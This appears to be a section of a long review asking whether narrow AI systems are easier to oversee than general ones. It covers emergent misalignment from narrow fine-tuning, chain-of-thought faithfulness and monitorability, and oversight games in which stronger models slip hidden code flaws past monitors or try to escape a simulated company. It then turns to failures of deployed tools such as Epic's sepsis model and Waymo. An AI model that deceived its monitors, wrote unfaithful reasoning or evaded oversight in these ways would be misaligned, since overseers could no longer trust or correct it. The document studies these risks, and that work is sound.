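Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea of a switch to an evil character. They measured how close a new prompt is to the training data inside the original model, before any fine-tuning:

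- distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt's activity and the average activity for the training prompts

The cosine similarity is 1 when the two patterns of activity point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and how evil the answers later became was −0.73. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such correlation. When Li and colleagues rewrote medical advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. This effect of format may help explain why insecure code and bad advice gave such different results elsewhere.

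If Li and colleagues are right, a developer could estimate before training which prompts a narrow dataset will affect. However, for three of their four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to answer badly, so the distance may partly measure open-endedness.

A third explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues, cited in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), found that training reaches general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the task. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules to confine the change to financial advice, but none did so without also making the model learn the task less well.

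These accounts are partly compatible, and some of the evidence is fragile. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 good examples made a misaligned model behave well again and seemed to protect it against further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the protection disappeared.

In all these studies, researchers chose the training data for its flaws. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, models trained on good advice gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. The risk of this effect is therefore probably low for a hospital that fine-tunes a model on accurate reports. But in at least one study, by Zhang and colleagues, models were fine-tuned on people's answers to chemistry questions from a public website, and even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though less than the answers with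 the fewest.

### Traces that an inspector can read

Narrow fine-tuning also has an advantage for inspectors, because it leaves marks that broader training does not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They had trained 20 of these themselves, on documents containing false facts, and took the rest from earlier studies. They gave 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text to each model and to its original version, and calculated:

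- trace = average activity after fine-tuning − average activity before

They measured this trace in the middle layer for each of the first five tokens of the text, then translated it into the words it most resembles. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "options". They also added a multiple of the trace to the fine-tuned model's activity while it answered ordinary requests. When they did this with the financial model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

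Minder and colleagues then gave these results to an AI agent, based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do and could ask it five questions. The agent identified at least the general subject or purpose for 91% of the models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but did not see the traces managed this for 39%. This standard was low, and the agent with the traces gave a detailed and mostly correct description for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them. For three of the six models with emergent misalignment, the agent with the traces reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour without asking any questions.

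The trace seems to arise because every training example shares a subject. A model can reduce its error a little by always favouring that subject, even in text about something else. When Minder and colleagues removed the trace from several models, the models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, but most became better at predicting ordinary text.

A developer can remove most of the trace quite easily by mixing ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one piece of web text for every ten training examples weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agents generally failed. In some models, the added text also made the intended training less effective. Broad training to hold conversations left little or no trace even without the added text.

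This is one of the few experiments in which narrow training itself made a model easier to inspect. The method helps an honest developer check for mistakes, but it gives less protection against a supplier who knows about it. The inspector also needs a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning. The trace shows only what fine-tuning added, because the subtraction cancels out the original model's skills, which both versions share.

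### A diagnostic specialist made from general models

MAI-DxO, Suleyman's main example of a system that excels within one domain, contains no medical model of its own. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single language model plays five doctors in turn. One keeps a list of the likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one objects to expensive tests, and one checks for mistakes. After they debate the case, the system can ask the patient a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

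The best results came from OpenAI's o3, a general-purpose model. Microsoft also ran the system on other GPT models and on models from the Gemini, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Llama families. In Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, King and Nori (2025) write that the system "turns any language model into a virtual panel of clinicians".

| System | Correct diagnoses | Cost of visits and tests per case |
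| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Most of the skill comes from the general model. Changing from GPT-4o to o3 raises accuracy by 29 percentage points, while putting o3 inside MAI-DxO adds at most 7. MAI-DxO's clearest contribution is matching o3's accuracy, or nearly so, for less than a third of the cost. The doctors worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines, so the gap between them and the system would probably be smaller in a hospital.

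King and Nori write that the system is easier to audit because its underlying model can be changed, but they report no measurement of this. An auditor could read the debate between the five simulated doctors as well as the diagnosis, but the debate may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If a hospital replaced o3 with another model, it would have to measure the system's accuracy again. Microsoft presented MAI-DxO as a research demonstration and said it would need safety testing, clinical validation and regulatory review before clinical use.

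### Whether a restricted interface is enough

One could reply that it doesn't matter whether a model is narrow inside, because it can do harm only through its outputs. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a language model and lets it answer only "fracture" or "no fracture". Even if the fine-tuning has given the model harmful tendencies unrelated to fractures, the only harm it can do is to give wrong answers, which the hospital can count.

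This is a good argument for an interface that allows only two words, and it explains why an overseer may reasonably care more about a model's permitted output than about what is inside it. It is weaker for MAI-DxO, which has only three kinds of action but writes its questions, test orders and diagnoses in free text. A harmful test order has the same form as a safe one. Restricting a medical system to medicine does not prevent bad medical advice, which many of the misaligned models had learned to give.

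Counting errors works only if the test cases resemble the ones that come later. Vetter and colleagues warn that harmless-looking datasets can give a model bad behaviour that appears only after deployment. A fracture detector might answer "no fracture" whenever a certain mark appears on the scan. Someone could also plant such a trigger in a small network trained from scratch, so a model that is narrow inside has no clear advantage here.

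A general model's behaviour can also change without further training. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study in which examples of bad medical or security advice in the prompt made 2% to 17% of a model's answers misaligned. A hospital that shows its model a few past cases before each new one would therefore have to check those cases too, whereas a network that takes only a scan as input has no prompt that could be corrupted.

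The skills are also in the model rather than the interface, which is why Relins and Birks judge a tool by its model and not by the product built around it. If a thief copies the fracture detector's weights, or the hospital later adds a chat window, whatever the original model could do may become available again. A thief who copied a network trained only on X-rays would gain nothing comparable. The pruned Llama might be closer to either case, and testing it on subjects other than Python would be an easy way to find out.

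## Experiments on how well people and monitors catch errors

A hospital can measure how often a narrow model fails by counting its wrong answers, but a doctor still has to notice each failure as it happens. Experiments suggest that people often miss these failures, even when the model has one task, a short output and a formula they can read. Language models can also write out their reasoning, which gives an overseer more to check, but how much this reveals seems to depend as much on the task's difficulty as on the model's size.

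### A formula that people could read

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model helps people notice its mistakes. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of apartments with the help of a model. One version of the model used only two facts about each apartment:

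- price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

Another version used all eight facts in the listing. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the model's answer. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment, so differences in people's behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. They priced ten ordinary apartments and then two with more bathrooms than bedrooms. One of these had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 to its price for the two extra bathrooms, which is far too much for a one-bedroom apartment.

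People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions followed theirs. Almost everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price than people who did not. On the other unusual apartment, people with no model made smaller errors than people who had one.

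A second experiment, with 750 people and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst on the ordinary apartments, though this comparison was not part of the original plan.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and this time seeing the weights did no harm. The fourth suggested why. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some of its 800 participants a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the weights again corrected the model less if they didn't get the message, but there was no reliable difference if they did. The most likely explanation is that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the apartment.

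These results count against the argument that oversight works for narrow models because the person adds context that the model lacks. In the two-feature version, people could see the number of bedrooms on the screen, but they made too little use of it even though the model's formula left it out.

The formula did, however, help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who read its weights to work out where the model would fail and designed the unusual apartments accordingly. A readable model may therefore be more useful to someone who examines it before release than to someone who uses it on one case after another. The participants were ordinary members of the public with one kind of formula, so experts with a short list of rules might do better. And because every version of the model was narrow, the experiments don't show whether people would catch more or fewer errors from a general-purpose one.

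### Doctors and wrong suggestions

Medical experts also accept wrong answers from narrow tools. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, and then chose their own. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

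| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The AI's suggestion was about as narrow as an output can be, and the radiologists had the image in front of them. Even the very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong.

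The size of the effect is less certain than the table suggests. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the suggestions came from the researchers, not from a working AI tool. In the main set, 30% of the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists also saw a suggestion for every image, so the study can't show how many of these mistakes they would have made without one.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) addressed both problems in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine radiologists read the same 20 brain scans with and without a commercial tool that marks possible aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). The two readings were at least four weeks apart, and the tool raised a false alarm on ten of the scans.

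The effect was smaller and depended on the readers' experience. Without the tool, the three inexperienced readers were certain that the falsely marked spot was harmless in 19 of 30 readings. With the tool, this fell to 7 of 30. For moderately experienced readers it fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The tool also helped the inexperienced readers find all of the aneurysms, compared with 69% without it, although they probably raised more false alarms of their own.

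Kim and colleagues studied the response to false alarms. Missed aneurysms could be a harder test, because no mark on the scan prompts the radiologist to look again, and many of the readers said they weren't very worried about the tool missing something. Two readers said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it, so the patient would still get the extra scan even though the radiologist had noticed the error.

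Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI tool without copying it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors' first diagnoses matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations where they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 where the AI ran in the background and they could not. The difference was not statistically significant.

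Doctors can also trust a tool too little. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal condition, examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Telling people to be more sceptical of a tool could therefore replace one kind of error with another.

RSNA lists possible safeguards such as showing how confident the tool is, teaching users how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for the decision. The apartment experiments give some reason to doubt that teaching users how the tool reasons would help. Having people judge each case before they see the model's answer, as in the third apartment experiment, might be more promising. Kim and colleagues instead told their readers to look at the tool's marks first. Judging first would probably take longer, though, and the tool had cut the average reading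 time from 179 to 136 seconds.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether general-purpose models' confident prose makes their errors harder to catch, though it calls this a plausible concern. These experiments weaken the case that people oversee narrow tools well, but they don't show that people oversee general ones any better.

### Written reasoning and how to test it

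A language model can write out a series of steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. A person or another model can then read the steps and look for mistakes or signs of bad intent. Most specialist models, such as AlphaFold or a chess network, do not produce a chain of thought.

The steps are useful for this only if they are faithful, meaning that they accurately represent the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers change the written steps and see what happens to the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used four such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters:

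- cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once;
- insert a mistake and let the model continue from there;
- replace the reasoning with rows of dots;
- reword it.

Suppose a model is asked what share of people own at least four televisions, given that 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. It writes out the multiplication and answers 7.2%. If someone changes 24% to 20% in the written steps and the answer becomes 6%, the model was using those steps. If the answer remains 7.2%, the model may have reached it another way.

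On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra problems it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The dots did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of writing steps doesn't come only from the extra computation. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so its wording probably didn't carry hidden useful information.

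Lanham and colleagues then compared how often models of different sizes changed their answers when allowed to reason. On seven of eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model did so more often than a 175-billion-parameter one. They concluded that smaller models may be the better choice where faithful reasoning matters. This is one of the few experimental results that directly favours small models for oversight, but on six of the tasks the 13-billion-parameter model also did better than even smaller models, which gained little or no accuracy from writing steps. The best size seems to be one at which the model can use the steps and still needs them.

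The measure is also open to doubt. A model that can answer a simple question immediately may write honest working that doesn't affect its answer. A weak model may favour one option, such as "A", whatever it writes. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) repeated the comparison on other families of models. Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, reports that the 2024 paper found small models looked far less unfaithful after a correction for this preference, and that the corrected measure largely tracked accuracy.

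### Larger models on harder tasks

Xin's own experiment used a task in which every correct step is known. Four boxes hold the letters A, B, C and D, and the model must track them through a series of swaps, writing down the contents after each one. Suppose the first swap gives B, A, C, D, and Xin replaces this line with a wrong but possible one, such as C, A, B, D. The next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. The model will write C, A, D, B if it relies on the altered line, or B, A, D, C if it works from the original problem.

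Xin tested 25 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The larger models relied on the text more in this task. The smallest Qwen3 model followed the change 18% of the time, and the largest almost always did. Without the steps, even the models that were good at the task did no better than guessing on problems with four or more swaps.

Xin argues that model size matters apart from ability, because the trend remains among capable models when only problems with correct earlier steps are counted. That control seems incomplete, because a model counts as following the change only if it also carries out all the remaining swaps correctly, and weaker models often fail at that. Most of their failures were sequences that matched neither the changed line nor the true one. The experiment is good evidence that capable models use their written steps on this task, but weaker evidence that small models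 ignore theirs.

On easier questions, size appears to have the opposite effect. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested a family of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on multiple-choice exam questions. Probes of the models' internal activity could predict the final answer earlier in the reasoning in larger models. The gap between what the probes could predict and what a monitor could tell from the text was narrower for smaller models, particularly in the first half of the reasoning. So a large model may write as if it were still weighing the options when its internal activity already points to one of them.

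These findings fit together fairly well, because writing the steps matters when a model can't do the task without them, and a larger model can do more tasks without them. Xin makes a similar argument and cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark in which more capable models tended to be harder to monitor, but less so when the important information shaped the intermediate steps. Xin's largest models were also starting to solve two-swap problems without writing anything, succeeding up to 58% of the time. If still larger models can do the same with longer problems, their written steps may become less informative.

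Another test checks whether the reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. Researchers add a hint to a question, find cases where the hint changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions relying on it. A model can pass one test and fail the other, since it may rely on every step it writes and still leave out the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Xin reports that across twelve open reasoning models, training method and model family predicted such mentions better than the number of parameters did.

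*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured two more basic properties: whether a person can follow the reasoning, and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Several frontier models scored highly on both when tested on difficult benchmarks. A clear and complete argument could still differ from the process that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues also say that their method doesn't replace tests of models that deliberately try to evade a monitor.

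This suggests a risk for specialised language models, but none of these studies tested it. Fine-tuning can make a task easy for a model that used to need written steps, so a hospital might end up with a more accurate model whose explanations reveal less about how it reached its answers. A small general model that still has to work through the problem in writing could be easier to monitor, though it would probably make more mistakes.

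### When the overseer is weaker

So far the overseer has faced a model that makes honest mistakes or writes misleading explanations. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied a harder case, in which a stronger system actively tries to get past a weaker one. They had language models play four games and gave each model two ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess:

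- overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

*G* is the overseer's rating at the game and *H* is the opponent's. The overseer succeeds half the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when the opponent's rating is 400 points higher.

Engels and colleagues then related these ratings to general ability, which they took from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They propose that skill at a game is flat below some minimum level of general ability, rises in a straight line above it, and flattens again once a player can't improve further. They checked this with a game where players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who reaches 1, 6, 11 or 16 can always win, so a model that has found this rule gains nothing from being more intelligent.

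They used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability. The predictions allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
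| --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right in half of the debates, so the figure for Debate is hardly better than the others. The predictions fall further as the gap grows, though the one for Debate levels off at about 50%.

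These numbers are extrapolations. In the programming game, even the strongest opponents won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% figure seems to depend on extending the lines to models stronger than any that played. Stronger models did better in that game mainly because more of their hidden flaws worked. Their working flaws were no harder to spot than those from weaker models. The opponents were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a model with its own aims.

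### Systems that are superhuman in one domain

The formula from Engels and colleagues suggests how narrow systems would differ, though they did not test any. It uses the opponent's skill at defeating oversight, *H*, and a system can be far better than people at its own task while having almost none of that skill. AlphaFold predicts protein structures better than any person could, but it can't argue, write programs or plan an escape. In all four games it would be on the flat part of the line, below the minimum ability needed to play. An overseer rated 600 points above its opponent would succeed about 97% of the time, however much better the opponent was at biology.

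This is one of the stronger arguments for narrow systems, but it would not hold for a specialist that keeps the general abilities of the language model it came from, or for one whose domain itself provides the means to deceive people. For example, a system that was superhuman only at programming would be hard to beat at the programming game, and one trained only to negotiate might do well at Mafia.

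A system may not need general ability to get past a particular overseer. If developers train a narrow system to produce outputs that one monitor approves of, it could find that monitor's blind spots without forming a plan, much as KataGo's attackers found its weakness.

Honest mistakes are a separate problem from deception, and they are harder to catch when the AI is better than people in its domain. AlphaZero is not deceptive, but if one of its moves had been an error, even the grandmasters who studied its ideas would have had trouble telling. People can overcome this difficulty only when they can recognise a right answer that they couldn't have found themselves, as with a proof that a small program can check, or when they can also reach the best possible performance on the task, as in the race to 21.

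Medical diagnosis, Suleyman's main example, often offers neither. The radiologists in the mammography experiment overlooked errors in a task they were trained to do themselves. A system much better than the radiologists would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would probably be in the cases they were least able to judge.

Specialisation might help more in the overseer than in the model being overseen. In the debates, greater capability helped the judges but barely helped the debaters. Engels and colleagues take this to suggest that a model specialised in oversight could remain effective against very persuasive opponents. But they tested only general-purpose judges, so nobody yet knows whether a narrow one would do as well.

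## The record of specialised systems in use

Specialised systems already inform decisions about patients, defendants and traffic, and people have often found serious faults in them only after release. Outsiders such as hospital researchers and journalists found many of these faults. The systems' narrow outputs made errors easier to count, but did not prevent them or ensure that anyone fixed them.

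### A sepsis score in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours, so early treatment matters. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to US hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. The model is small, has one task and outputs one number. It uses logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient.

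Hundreds of hospitals had adopted Epic's sepsis prediction model by the time it was independently tested in Michigan, about three years after it came on the market. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) reported the test, which covered 38,455 hospital stays, in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, but the AUC in Michigan was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all patients. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

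Epic objected to the threshold, saying that a higher one would suit doctors and nurses better because it would cause fewer false alarms (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). That is true, but a higher threshold would also have missed more than 67% of the cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds.

The gap arose mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at noon, and a doctor notices at three o'clock and orders antibiotics. An alert at half past two would be early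 by Epic's definition but two and a half hours late by a clinical one. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis.

This is a problem for Relins and Birks's argument that a fixed task makes accuracy measurable. Epic measured the model's accuracy, but against labels that recorded what doctors had noticed. Reading the formula would not have revealed the fault in the labels, though it might have exposed another part of the problem. Antibiotic orders were among the inputs, so the score could rise after a doctor already suspected an infection.

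Another health tool had a similar fault. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *Automated Decision Systems and Frontier Models* (2025) describes a 2019 study of a tool for identifying high-risk patients. The tool gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick White patients because the health system had spent less on their care in the past.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that used a different definition of sepsis and could be trained further on each hospital's own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For the last row of the table, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

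| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of model | Weighted sum | Many decision trees combined |
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version performs better at every site, although it is harder to interpret than a weighted sum. Most of its alerts are still false. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100 across sites, so a hospital that copied another's setting could get very different results. For the first version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists external tests with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. Relins and Birks expect findings about a narrow tool in one place to be useful in another, but here their main use was to show that the tool should be tested again at each new site.

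The correction has also spread slowly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Recalls of medical devices

Epic's model is only one product and may not be typical. Two studies cover the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 2024. About three-quarters of these devices are for radiology. Neither study sorted the devices by how narrow they are, but probably very few contain a general-purpose model.

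Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 60 of 950 devices a total of 182 times. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of these recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same route, known as 510(k). That route does not require manufacturers to test a device on patients beforehand. When the study ended in November 2024, 108 of the recalls remained unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

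Lee and colleagues also found that devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices and found a weaker link. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After allowing for other differences between the two groups, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one. The uncertainty around both figures is much larger than the difference between them.

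A clinical study may also provide little assurance. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found studies for 13 of 43 recalled devices, but details of the study design for only four of those 13.

Some of these recalls probably had little to do with AI, so the recall rates are not failure rates for AI models. Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that consist of software alone. The problem they found most often among recalled devices was that people had not used the device as its manufacturer expected, which a manufacturer could fail to foresee even if it knew the model's exact error rate.

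### COMPAS and secrecy

In 2018 Dressel and Farid found that a model using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, the commercial tool that Rudin criticised.

Like Rudin's list of rules, this suggests that the task doesn't require a model too complicated for people to follow. The obstacle is that the COMPAS formula is secret. A defendant can't use a simpler model to check a COMPAS score, because two equally accurate tools may still disagree about a particular person. The California committee's paper adds that when a government uses a secret formula, people struggle to understand or challenge decisions about their liberty, which raises due process questions.

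Outsiders could still measure COMPAS's errors, since that takes only the scores and a record of later arrests. ProPublica did this in 2016 and found, according to the California committee, that Black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as high risk, and that white defendants were more likely to be wrongly rated as low risk.

However, counting errors by group does not settle whether a tool is fair. Suppose police later rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of those flagged in each group are later rearrested. In the first group, the tool has wrongly flagged 20 of the 50 people who were not rearrested, or 40%. In the second, it has wrongly flagged 8 of 80, or 10%. Flags are equally accurate in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are four times as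 likely to be flagged if they belong to the first group. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates, a developer who equalises one of these measures will generally make the other unequal. A narrow output makes this conflict visible, but people still have to decide which measure matters more.

Secrecy also covers more than the formula. The California committee's paper cites the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which its developers trained on just 452 defendants from Ohio and which several other states now use. Anyone who knew this could question the tool's use in those states without seeing its weights.

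Epic's sepsis model raised the same issue in a milder form. Epic said its customers had "complete transparency", while the Michigan researchers were concerned that a proprietary model was opaque. Both could be right, because a hospital may see things that patients and independent researchers can't. Singh wanted more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily.

Access to a system's internals therefore doesn't depend on how narrow the system is. Relins and Birks point out that an organisation using a commercial general-purpose model over the internet can't examine the model's internals either. A regulator could require disclosure from suppliers of both kinds of system. A court that chose a narrow tool without requiring disclosure would gain little from the tool's simplicity.

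### Driverless taxis

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes a much more detailed record. A self-driving car has a narrow purpose, and its outputs are limited to steering, accelerating and braking, but it has to deal with almost anything that can happen on a road.

Waymo calculates that its cars had 0.67 crashes involving an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. The comparison covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. The company also calculates a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

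The human figure comes from police reports. Waymo adjusted it by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and by assuming that people fail to report 32% of injury crashes. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would still be about 74%. Other researchers can repeat the calculation, because Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal government and publishes the data behind its figures. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

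There are still reasons for caution about Waymo's crash record. Reimer, an MIT researcher interviewed for *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), notes that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles belong to earlier versions. The figures for human drivers also leave out freeways, where Waymo had its most serious trouble in 2026.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past warning signs into freeway construction zones six times in April. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo paused its freeway rides, began updating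 the software in June and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

The update did not solve the problem. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It later recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, keeping them off freeways as an interim remedy. Waymo issued a second recall for a fault it had already corrected, in which cars did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand.

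According to Waymo, none of the autumn incidents in closed lanes caused a collision or an injury, so they would add nothing to its count of injury crashes. The low crash rate is therefore compatible with the freeway ban, because the cars may well be much safer than human drivers on ordinary streets and still have a fault that could kill a road worker. The number of incidents cannot be converted into an error rate without knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled correctly.

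Besides construction zones and police signals, recent recalls concerned cars that moved off while a school bus still had its stop signals on (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025) and cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a narrow purpose lets engineers list what might go wrong. Any such list for a driverless car would surely include these four situations, but a system can still fail at a hazard its engineers know about.

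Waymo could correct faults faster than Epic because it owns all its cars. It could update the whole fleet or take it off freeways within days, whereas many hospitals kept the old sepsis model for years. This advantage comes from central control, which the supplier of a general-purpose model also has if customers use the model over the internet.

### What makes errors countable

All these cases fit fairly well with the idea that a bounded output lets people count errors after release but doesn't prevent them. In 2022, for example, Toronto used a tool to predict when bacteria made public beaches unsafe. According to the California committee's paper, beaches stayed open on 64% of the days when the water was unsafe, and officials never overrode the tool. Because the tool's output was so narrow, officials could check it against later water samples and count the errors exactly, but too late to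 protect swimmers.

Counting also requires someone to learn the right answer, and using a system can make this harder. If a court keeps a defendant in jail because of a high risk score, nobody finds out whether that person would have been rearrested if released. In their sepsis study, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, which may make the alert look correct. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new model came into use, so this effect was probably small in their study.

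A device with a clean record may have faults that nobody has reported. Ren and colleagues searched safety notices from 18 European countries and a US database of problem reports, and found no entry for 22 of the 43 recalled devices, even though these devices had known faults.

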